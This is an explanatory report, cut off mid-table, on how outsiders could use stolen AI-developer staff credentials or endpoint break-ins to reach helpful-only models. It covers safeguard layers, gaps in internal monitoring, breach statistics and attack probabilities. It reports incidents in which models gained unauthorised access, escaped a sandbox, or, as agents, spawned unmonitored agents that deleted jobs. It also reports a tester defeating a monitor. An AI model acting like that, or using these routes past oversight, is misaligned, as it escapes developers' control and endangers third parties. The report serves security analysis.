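# Stolen staff logins as a way to use an AI developer's unrestricted models

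## What does a staff login at an AI developer open that a public account does not?

Stolen access is the unauthorised use of an AI model that stays on its developer's machines. An outsider takes over an account, key or service that already has permission to use the model, then asks it questions and gets answers. Weight theft is a different crime, in which the thief copies the model itself and can then run it anywhere.

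AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the public access to large language models through chat websites and programming interfaces. Their employees also use models to write code, run experiments and test what the next model can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Most models go through this stage before launch. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company first, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Claude Opus 4.6 went to staff before customers, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026).

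A staff account and a public account can look the same on screen, but they may differ in which model answers and which safeguards apply.

### From a login to a running model

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it, including to remove its refusals. Developers therefore try to limit how many accounts can access that file. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company-wide security drive reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights.

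Employees and customers can use a model without access to the file that holds its weights. A server loads the weights and runs the model, and users reach it through a model endpoint, the network address that receives prompts and returns answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is that network plus its interface, data and safety filters. The same model can be part of many systems. For example, a company can use the same weights to run one endpoint with filters for the public and another without them for its researchers.

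An endpoint responds to anyone who presents a valid credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system. Credentials include passwords, access keys (long strings of characters that programs send with their requests) and session tokens (data that keeps a user logged in). A thief who copies a live session token may not need a password, and often doesn't need a one-time code either, because the real user has already passed those checks. Many companies also use single sign-on (SSO), which lets an employee log in once and then move between email, documents, code and internal tools. Anyone holding that employee's session can do much the same, within the employee's permissions.

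A breach's exposure is everything it puts within the intruder's reach, which can extend well beyond the service where the theft happened. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The thieves used the tokens to get into those records and search them for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. They were not after an AI model, but at a company whose internal tools include one, the same kind of search could lead to a model endpoint.

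### One request through a public account

Suppose a stranger wants working code to break into a hospital's remote-access software, and decides to ask a public chatbot for it.

The stranger needs an account. Developers limit who may have one, for instance by country, but they often know little about the person behind it. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls on June 30. Developers check identity more strictly when a customer asks for fewer safeguards. Anthropic's February report, for example, lists manual vetting for users whom the company exempts from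 certain filters. An ordinary sign-up involves no such vetting, so the stranger probably gets in.

The request then goes through a misuse classifier, a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks those on dangerous subjects. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time on the inputs and outputs of its generally released models to block prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development and offensive exploit writing. The hospital request plainly falls into this category. Classifiers also produce false alarms. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models, so its classifiers can block a harmless prompt when it isn't clearly safe, and many of the actions they block are routine in professional security testing.

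A prompt that gets past the classifier, perhaps because the stranger has disguised it, reaches a model that has itself been trained to refuse. Anthropic attributes Claude's protective behaviour partly to human feedback and partly to a "constitution", a written set of principles used in training. The tendency to refuse is in the model's weights rather than in a separate system like the classifier. Jailbreaks target this training. Hurel and colleagues describe a jailbreak as input that tricks the model into ignoring its safety training, while the model itself stays unchanged and the effect resets after the session. If the jailbreak works and the model starts writing the code, a classifier on the output side can still block it.

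Account monitoring happens after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess the conversation. The model reports whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a human should review the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison was with another classifier, these figures measure agreement between two detectors and do not account for misuse that both miss. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

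The developer can then ban the account. Users rarely win appeals. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic counted about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. A banned user keeps any answers already received and may open another account. But bans make a long project harder, because someone who needs hundreds of answers over several weeks has to avoid detection every time.

These details all come from Anthropic, and other developers may arrange their layers differently.

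### The same request through a staff account

The hospital request now comes from a hijacked staff account with access to a helpful-only model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

The unrestricted models that a staff login opens are built without refusal training, so an intruder can ask outright for the code they want, without using a jailbreak or disguising the request.

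An intruder with a stolen staff login also avoids the limits on sign-up. The company interviewed and hired the real employee, and the intruder gets the access that employee was trusted with. The remaining barrier is the security of the login itself.

It is less certain that a staff login also avoids the misuse classifier. The classifier is a separate program, so a developer could give staff a helpful-only model and leave the classifier running, which would still block the hospital code. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies might run their internal models with incomplete guardrails, but knew of no public evidence either way. Some evidence has since appeared in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging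 of dangerous biological content.

That second effect matters for the last layer, developers' monitoring of how their own staff use models. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to cover most forms of internal use in which its frontier models act as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps. But the expansion followed incidents in which models had misbehaved, and a monitor designed to detect a model escaping its test environment may miss a person asking for attack code. The hospital request, which stands out when it comes from a public account, also looks like routine work when it comes from an employee whose job is to measure how well models can hack.

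A staff login that reaches a helpful-only model bypasses refusal training and sign-up limits, and may bypass or weaken the other safeguards. "Unrestricted model" is a broader term for any model offered without the refusals or the classifiers that the public version has, so it means little unless the missing safeguards are specified. If only the classifiers are off, the model still refuses an openly harmful request. A helpful-only model with its classifiers on will try to comply, but the classifiers may block its output.

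Developers keep unrestricted models because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. Anthropic reduces safeguards for outside testers so that they can measure a model's abilities accurately. Developers also need harmful prompts and answers to build safeguards, since a classifier learns what to block from examples.

### Fewer safeguards or a stronger model

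A staff account may add two quite different things to what the public can get, and discussions of internal models often run them together.

A staff login can give access to a version of a public model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's February report separately assesses a variant it calls "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals", at a time when the ordinary Opus 4.6 was on general sale. An intruder who reached that variant would get roughly the same knowledge and skill as any paying customer, with fewer barriers to using them for harm. The size of this advantage depends on how hard the public safeguards are to bypass, and if an easy jailbreak gets the same answer, the stolen login only makes getting it more convenient.

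The other is greater capability, in a model that the public cannot use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August on an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's top model. An outsider cannot reach such a model by jailbreaking, because no public account gives access to it. The gap in capability need not be large. The Next Web put Model 2 about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars. It also reported that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. A developer may therefore know less about what an intruder could do with its newest internal model than about what customers can do with a released one.

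Greater capability and missing safeguards don't always come together in an internal model. A stronger model may refuse the hospital request as firmly as the public one does, and a helpful-only model may be a year old and well behind what is on sale. The two do coincide in the months before a launch. Anthropic evaluated several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6 during its training, and any developer that tests a new model this way will for a time have one that is stronger than the best public model and follows instructions without refusing. Release gives the public the same capability, but the difference in safeguards remains for as long as the company keeps the helpful-only version running. What a breach exposes therefore depends on when it happens as well as which account is stolen.

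### Who the intruder is

In stolen access, an outsider such as a criminal group or a state's intelligence service acquires a staff identity or breaks into an endpoint.

Breaking into an endpoint can remove different safeguards than a stolen login does. Where the classifiers run as separate programs in front of the model, an intruder who reaches the server behind them can use the public model without its filters, but the model keeps its refusal training, which is in the weights. A stolen login to a helpful-only model may instead give the intruder a model that lacks refusal training but still runs behind classifiers. An intruder at the server may also leave no trace under any employee's name, which gives the company one less way to notice.

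A malicious employee has the same access as someone who steals that employee's login, and Hurel and colleagues group insiders with state-sponsored and criminal groups as adversaries who deliberately exploit access. But the employee logs in from the usual machine at the usual hour, so checks for suspicious logins find nothing, and the company has to rely on vetting and narrow permissions. A login sold by an employee is a borderline case, but it counts as stolen access once the buyer uses it. Contractors and outside testers can also hold credentials for models with reduced safeguards, and Hurel and colleagues include the compromise of testers' credentials among their seven categories of risk. A thief who steals these credentials gets much the same access through a company whose security the developer does not control.

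This report does not cover people who jailbreak a model through a public account, because they use their own accounts and still have to get past the safeguards. It also mostly excludes people who hijack a customer's account. The customer is billed for the hijacker's use, but the hijacker faces the same classifiers and refusals as other users, unless the customer is among the few with an exemption.

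In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had intentionally run the models without cyber safeguards, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. The models acted on their own, with no intruder involved, which is a separate problem from a stolen login. The incidents are still relevant to the value of a stolen login, because the models lacked the kind of safeguard that a staff login might remove, and they got into systems nobody had asked them to attack.

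## Which safeguards are missing from the models that staff use?

Which safeguards are missing depends on whose account an intruder has taken. Ordinary employees of an AI developer use a company assistant for code and office work. Some researchers use helpful-only models, and automated test systems run models with certain safeguards switched off. Anthropic has described all three arrangements in its risk reports. There is much less evidence about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and most of it comes from outside observers.

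### Ordinary staff

An ordinary Anthropic employee mostly works with the same model that customers buy. In February 2026 that model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Its refusals are trained into the weights, so they apply to employees too. Anthropic also makes versions that refuse less, but it does not generally use them for everyday advice or in Claude Code, its coding tool. Someone who hijacked a typical engineer's account that month would probably have gotten the same refusals as a paying customer.

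Misuse classifiers cover staff accounts less consistently. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that its automatic monitoring for misuse such as bioweapons development was "deployed heavily but not universally on internal traffic". It gave no percentage there and did not say which staff or tools were not covered. Monitoring may also flag a conversation only after the model has answered, so the statement doesn't show how often a classifier would block an employee's request.

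The internal-use flag that The Next Web described is more direct evidence, since it implies that some staff traffic ran without biological classifiers by design. It is unclear whether all employees' traffic carried the flag by default or whether teams had to ask for it. Anthropic later had a model search the affected platforms for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, who were presumably doing safety work.

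Anthropic also monitors what its models do when staff use them as agents. In February, a supervising model checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read around 20 transcripts. A small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they handled customers' private data.

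The monitoring system had grown by the time of the August risk report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor then covered models' reasoning and answers for most internal users. Another covered a quarter of the exchanges in common coding tools where the model might take a consequential action. Anthropic sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. It did not monitor some non-coding use, though it logged most of it.

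These monitors look for a model that deceives its user, sabotages a task or weakens the company's security, not for a user with bad intentions. They cover agents' coding work most and ordinary conversations with the model least.

The monitoring systems have gaps even for their intended purpose. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking its monitoring system, which caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. The system also doesn't cover some employees. In one case from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched more agents, which also ran unmonitored and without permission checks. Anthropic noticed because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster,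 apparently by accident. No intruder was involved, but a thief with that employee's login might also have been able to run agents without monitoring or permission checks.

### Researchers with helpful-only models

Anthropic makes a helpful-only version of each production model it tests. In April 2026 it mentioned a limited-refusal version even of Claude Mythos Preview, which it was then offering only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to the February report, the company makes such versions by lightly retraining finished models to refuse less. In automated tests, the resulting model almost never refused, even when its standing instructions told it to. The rare refusals involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. An intruder who wanted help stealing weights might therefore have been refused occasionally, but Anthropic found these refusals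 hard to reproduce, so they offer little protection.

Anthropic uses helpful-only models to produce training data for classifiers, to measure the worst that a stolen or jailbroken model could do, and to play users with dangerous knowledge during safety audits. Several of these jobs run automatically, so some of the credentials that give access to a helpful-only model probably belong to programs rather than people.

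Anthropic's account of these models is organised by task, which suggests that researchers get access because their work requires it and not because they are on the staff. In that account, Anthropic doesn't say who approves access, whether it expires, how many people have it, or whether misuse classifiers run on helpful-only traffic. The classifiers are probably off at least for tests of how much dangerous biology a model knows, because blocking that content would defeat the purpose of the tests.

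At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. These protections are mostly containment and monitoring rather than refusals, but Anthropic would hardly need the controls unless some staff could already run less protected agents by accident.

### Models under test

A cyber evaluation, which tests how well a model can hack, may run thousands of times, with software rather than a person sending the prompts. Anthropic runs such tests itself, and it gives models with reduced cyber safeguards to outside evaluators and some early-access partners.

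The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 came from such tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another on August 4. Claude Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. OpenAI also disclosed in July that, during one of its own cyber evaluations, its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic summarised that disclosure without mentioning whether OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals.

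Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects when a model under test tries to break out of its sandbox, blocks the action and alerts a human. It has also asked external evaluators to keep access keys outside the sandbox. This protects the keys from the model under test, but not from someone who breaks into the evaluator's other machines.

### How many people lack which safeguards

Anthropic has published several figures on people who can use its models without some of the usual safeguards, but most of these figures are for customers and contractors. The table shows the figures as of February 2026, except for the contractors, who had access from May 2025 to April 2026.

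| Who | What was missing | How many | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors on human-feedback platforms | Biological classifiers and their logging | About 50,000 | The Next Web |
| One large life-sciences company | Real-time classifiers | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anthropic |
| Users of Claude Gov, on classified US government networks | Some refusals; classifiers not required | No fixed limit | Anthropic |
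| Other exempt users | Real-time classifiers | A few hundred | Anthropic |
| Researchers with helpful-only models | Nearly all refusals | No figure in Anthropic's account of these models | Anthropic |

The largest of these groups was made up of contractors who write and rate answers that help train Anthropic's models. Anthropic had mistakenly applied the internal-use flag to their traffic. They produced around 133 million exchanges in eleven months, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people it worries about, those seeking help with known chemical or biological weapons.

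There is no sign that this led to harm. Excluding the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, all but 62 of the high-risk transcripts came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

The episode is more informative about how far to trust official counts. When Anthropic published its February report, the contractors' filters had been off for about nine months without the company knowing. The report listed roughly 10,000 exemptions outside government, while about five times as many contractors had unfiltered access. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely. Its policy on who should have unrestricted access may therefore be a poor guide to who has it, among staff as well as contractors.

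Customers are not exempt by default, and since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations to individual employees with a demonstrable need, rather than to the whole organisation. It presents this as a rule for customers and does not state whether its own staff must also show a need. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed abuse of customers' exemptions as one way to get sustained dangerous help, separate from the theft of weights. By February it had specifically considered the theft of an exempt customer's access key, which it judged unlikely but not implausible.

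### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers very probably have helpful-only models. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it was industry practice to experiment with both helpful-only models and base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also describes helpful-only models as common at leading AI companies, for use by staff and in evaluations. Neither source breaks this down by company.

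The best evidence is about OpenAI. In spring 2026 it announced GPT-5.4 Cyber and, three weeks later, GPT-5.5 Cyber, variants of its public models that vetted security professionals can use under supervision. It trained the first to be better at hacking and to refuse less, and the second mainly to refuse less. Its safety framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk, even if the model is never released. None of this establishes whether misuse classifiers run on OpenAI employees' traffic, whether employees get exemptions by default or by role, or how many have them.

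Stix and colleagues show that Google and Meta use AI internally, but give no evidence of the safeguards on that use. By 2024, Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. Meta deployed a code-writing system, TestGen-LLM, only inside the company, for work on Instagram and Facebook. The only evidence on xAI is indirect. According to thezvi, its head, Elon Musk, said some months before August 2026 that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. That might mean xAI has weaker internal safeguards, or only that it organises safety work differently. For all three companies, it remains unclear who can use unrestricted models and whether classifiers apply to staff.

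This imbalance in disclosure makes it risky to rank the developers. The Next Web judged in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures. Anthropic may look worse than the others partly because it has disclosed more, and a competitor with the same mislabelled traffic might not have found it yet.

### Are the most dangerous models inside the companies?

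Stix and colleagues predicted that the most advanced AI systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that companies would keep a growing number there permanently. They expected companies to profit more from using these systems for their own research than from selling access, and to avoid helping competitors. They also suspected that internal safeguards might be weaker, though they called this speculative, because safeguards often reduce what a model can do and a company has less reputation at stake when only its employees use the model.

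*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes the stronger claim that the most capable and potentially dangerous models "likely operate" out of public view. Its examples include helpful-only models and models that developers have trained to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a criminal might achieve with them. Another example is "model organisms", which researchers train to cheat or deceive in order to study that behaviour.

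These are different kinds of danger. A model organism that cheats on its tasks may be a poor tool for a criminal who wants reliable instructions. Many other internal models are weak. In its February inventory, Anthropic lists internal models for narrow jobs such as producing training data, and states that none was more capable than Opus 4.6. However, *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the inventory seems to group variants under the name of the model they came from, so a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 would not have its own entry.

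Some models that lack safeguards are also available outside the companies. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Claude Gov was more willing than the ordinary model to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended, and in February Anthropic was not monitoring its use. Using Claude Gov requires a security clearance and an accredited government network. The claim about closed doors fits best when "inside" includes these partners, contractors and government users.

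Staff have sometimes, but not always, had access to a more capable model than the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release. In February 2026, Anthropic's best model was already on sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it had by then been available inside the company for at least six weeks. An intruder who reached the right staff account in mid-March would therefore have found a much stronger model than the one on sale, though a month earlier the same account might have offered nothing more capable than a subscription did.

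By August Anthropic had Model 2, which it does not plan to release. Stix and colleagues had predicted that developers would keep some models unreleased. The August report described Model 2 as a smaller advance than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a test of finding the causes of past problems in Anthropic's own work, Model 2 solved 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic specialised it for internal tasks. If so, its advantage might be smaller on the work an intruder would want done.

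The gap may have widened since then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far stronger than anything they offered the public. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills wrote that the companies had struggled to contain or control these models in tests, and that many employees no longer thought the strongest could be sold safely. Some insiders were confident the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

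OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Neither company disputed that the stronger models exist. The claim that they are far stronger still depends on insiders' judgement, which is harder to check than a test score. The report does not specify which employees can use the models or what safeguards apply. Staff at the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, a staff login would give access to a more capable model permanently, not just in the months before a launch.

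## What has to go right for an attacker between a stolen login and a working model?

Most stolen logins at an AI developer would probably not lead to an unrestricted model. An outsider has to meet four conditions in turn:

1. Identity: the outsider gets a credential belonging to an employee, a supplier or a program with access to the company's systems.
2. Session: those systems accept the credential when the outsider uses it.
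3. Role: the account has permission to use an unrestricted model, or leads to another account that does.
4. Time: the outsider keeps access for long enough to get what they want from the model.

Failure at any of these ends the attempt, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(identity) × P(session | identity) × P(role | identity, session) × P(time | identity, session, role)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(session | identity) is the chance that the systems accept the session given that the outsider already has the credential.

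The chances have to be conditional because how an outsider meets one condition affects the others. A researcher who can use a helpful-only model may have a better-protected login than a recruiter. In that case, a thief who targets the researcher is more likely to reach the right role but less likely to get the session accepted. If an employee sells access, getting the session accepted is much easier because the employee can help the buyer log in.

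### How often breaches start with a stolen credential

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in many industries from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, 13% of them started with the abuse of credentials, down from 22% a year earlier. The new figure would have been 16% if Verizon had not started to count pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) separately. Software flaws started 31% of breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report that credentials have not ranked first.

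Intruders also use credentials after getting in by other means. Verizon found that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some point, more than involved any other method it compared.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports similar figures in *M-Trends 2026*, based on a smaller set of intrusions it investigated in 2025. It also reports separately on intrusions into cloud services, which are probably a closer comparison for an AI developer.

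| How the intrusion started | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting (Verizon) or voice phishing (Mandiant) | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Third party, such as a supplier | Counted separately | 5% | 17% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% | 14% |

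In the cloud cases, stolen credentials and the two kinds of phishing together account for 54% of intrusions, and software flaws account for 6%. Some phishing is meant to install malware rather than steal a login.

All of these figures are shares of successful intrusions. They show that stolen credentials are a common way in, but not how likely an attempt is to succeed, so they can't supply the probabilities in the formula. If criminals try stolen passwords constantly, passwords could start many breaches even though nearly every attempt fails.

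### Where the credentials come from

Phishing tricks a person into handing over a credential or approving access. In one campaign that Mandiant tracks, attackers posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change the settings for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity beyond the password. Help desk staff at an AI developer could therefore be a target even if they have no access to unrestricted models.

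An outsider can also buy a login. Criminals use malicious programs called infostealers to collect passwords and session tokens from infected computers, and brokers sell the stolen data. Help Net Security reports that half of ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak were attacked within 95 days of the leak. This suggests that buyers act fairly quickly, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the attackers used the leaked credentials.

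*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a market for AI accounts. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. His team analysed infostealer logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The logs contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI providers and dozens of working access keys. Sellers sometimes offer AI access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. Kirk's findings concern customers' accounts, but an infostealer on the computer of an AI developer's employee could collect a staff session in the same way.

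Some credentials leak without malware or deception, when programmers leave access keys in source code or companies accidentally expose databases that contain passwords. Mandiant counts these in the same category as logins from infostealers and criminal forums, so its 9% figure doesn't show how much each source contributes.

Suppliers are another source of stolen credentials. Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. That figure includes flaws in a supplier's software as well as the theft of a supplier's credentials. The theft of Drift's tokens was of the second kind. For an AI developer, third parties include outside testers.

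Staff can also sell their credentials. Mandiant found evidence of criminal groups bribing employees or contractors for corporate logins, though most of the malicious insiders in its 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers.

The evidence is thinnest for tokens held by AI agents, which need credentials to work with code, files and other services. Verizon forecasts that attackers will use service and machine accounts as agents spread. The nearest real case in Mandiant's report is malware that used AI tools already installed on a victim's computer to search for files, then tried to steal tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use. Mandiant doesn't describe these as the agents' own tokens. An agent's tokens could be valuable at an AI developer, where some automated tests run on helpful-only models.

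### From a credential to the right account

A password alone often fails to meet the second condition, because logging in also requires a code or a physical key. A stolen session token can bypass this check, but only until it expires. Kirk notes that the token also fails if the company accepts connections only from known addresses and the thief connects from elsewhere.

Many organisations don't apply even basic login checks to every account. In one dataset that Verizon cites, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without MFA on a cloud infrastructure service. AI developers may well do better than this broad sample, but one neglected account can be enough for an attacker.

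An attacker is less likely to meet the third condition by luck. If other developers reserve helpful-only models for particular research tasks, as Anthropic does, a randomly chosen employee's login would probably give access only to a model with its usual refusals.

An intruder whose stolen account can't reach the model can look for one that can. Email, internal documents and code may contain other credentials, and the account itself may have permissions that nobody meant it to keep. Verizon describes excessive privileges as pervasive in cloud services. In Verizon's data, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak-password and permission problems in third-party companies' systems. At an AI developer, a researcher might keep access to a helpful-only model long after the project that required it ends. But searching takes time and gives the company more chances to notice the intruder.

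A more patient attacker can first choose whose login to steal. AI researchers often publish under their own names, so an outsider can reasonably guess who tests models for dangerous abilities. The attacker then has to steal a login from one of a few people rather than from any employee.

An intruder who wants a single answer needs only minutes, while one who wants help with a long project could need weeks. The median intrusion in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122 days. Victims were the first to notice 52% of all intrusions, and they learned of the rest from an outside organisation or the attackers.

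These periods cover an intruder's whole stay in a network, but access to one model could end much sooner, for example when a session expires or the real employee notices something odd. The figures also leave out undetected intrusions. Two weeks would still be more than enough for the hospital request described earlier, as long as the session kept working.

Several attackers can meet the four conditions between them. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into companies and then pass the access to others. Mandiant found that the median time before a second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A thief with no interest in AI could therefore supply a staff login to someone who wants the model.

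### Breaking into the endpoint instead

The second route doesn't use a staff identity at all. An intruder exploits a flaw in the software that runs the model, or in a server next to it, and sends prompts from there. This replaces the first two conditions with a successful break-in. The third condition then concerns the model on that server and not the permissions of an account:

P(success by break-in) = P(break-in) × P(unrestricted model | break-in) × P(time | break-in, unrestricted model)

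The middle term may be higher than the chance that a random login has the right role, because an intruder who reaches even the public model without going through the classifiers has escaped one safeguard.

If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B), where A and B are the chances of success by login and by break-in. But the routes often overlap, because an intruder may need a staff login to reach the internal network where the endpoint runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that real attacks typically combine several methods.

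The flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's cases were in ordinary business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, so the high share of breaches that start with software flaws doesn't mean model endpoints are easy to break into.

### Which attackers could do this

RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, has published the most detailed estimates of what different attackers can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. The report is about weight theft, but many of the methods also apply to stolen access. The right-hand column relates each category to the conditions above.

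| RAND's category | Examples | Where it could help with stolen access |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws | Break-in |
| Compromising existing credentials | Deceiving staff, using exposed logins, gaining extra permissions | Identity, role |
| Undermining the access control system | Flaws or back doors in the login system | Session |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings, less secure ways to log in | Session, role |
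| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in the software that runs models | Break-in |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, reaching isolated networks | Identity |
| Unauthorised physical access | Planted devices, armed break-ins | Identity, break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromising a supplier's service or code | Identity, break-in |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | Identity |

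"Compromising existing credentials" is the category closest to a stolen login. It covers social engineering (deceiving people, as in phishing), password cracking, exposed credentials, and what RAND calls "expanding illegitimate access", which includes moving from an account with limited access to one with more.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes. The first is roughly an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the second is a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third covers both insiders and crime groups of about ten experts with $1 million. The fourth is a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people and $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. RAND scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class, and the table shows these scores as chances of success.

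| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | Routine state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Password cracking | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
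| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Flaws in the software that runs models | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

Even amateurs have a fair chance of getting credentials, while the other two methods in the table, bribery and exploiting flaws in model software, mostly require a crime group or a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar result in their 2026 follow-up, which studied the theft of research ideas instead of weights. Their experts rated exposed credentials and social engineering as feasible for every class of attacker, mainly because these methods rely more on human and organisational mistakes than on technical skill.

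RAND's percentages are for an average technology company with only basic security. A large AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI should be harder to attack. RAND counts an attack as a success if it gets the attacker usefully closer to the weights, even if it doesn't complete the theft. Each score is for the attacker in a class who is most able to use the method, so some of the high scores for crime groups may describe insiders.

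RAND's scores also can't go straight into the formula, because they already include an attacker's ability to carry out any earlier steps that a method requires. Multiplying the score for exposed credentials by the score for expanding access would therefore count some of the difficulty twice.

The experts largely agreed about credentials and other digital methods, but much less about bribery and suppliers. They were very uncertain about attacks specific to AI. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of social engineering could change very rapidly, and Mandiant now reports that attackers use AI for it.

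### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group wants a helpful-only model and will take any staff login it can find at one AI developer. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from breach data. The group has a 50% chance of finding a login, and a 40% chance that the company's systems accept it. Only 5% of staff accounts can use a helpful-only model. If the group gets that far, it has a 50% chance of keeping access long enough.

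0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The group would succeed about once in 200 attempts. Setting each condition to 100% in turn, while leaving the others unchanged, shows which one matters most.

| Condition | Illustrative chance | Overall chance if this condition were certain |
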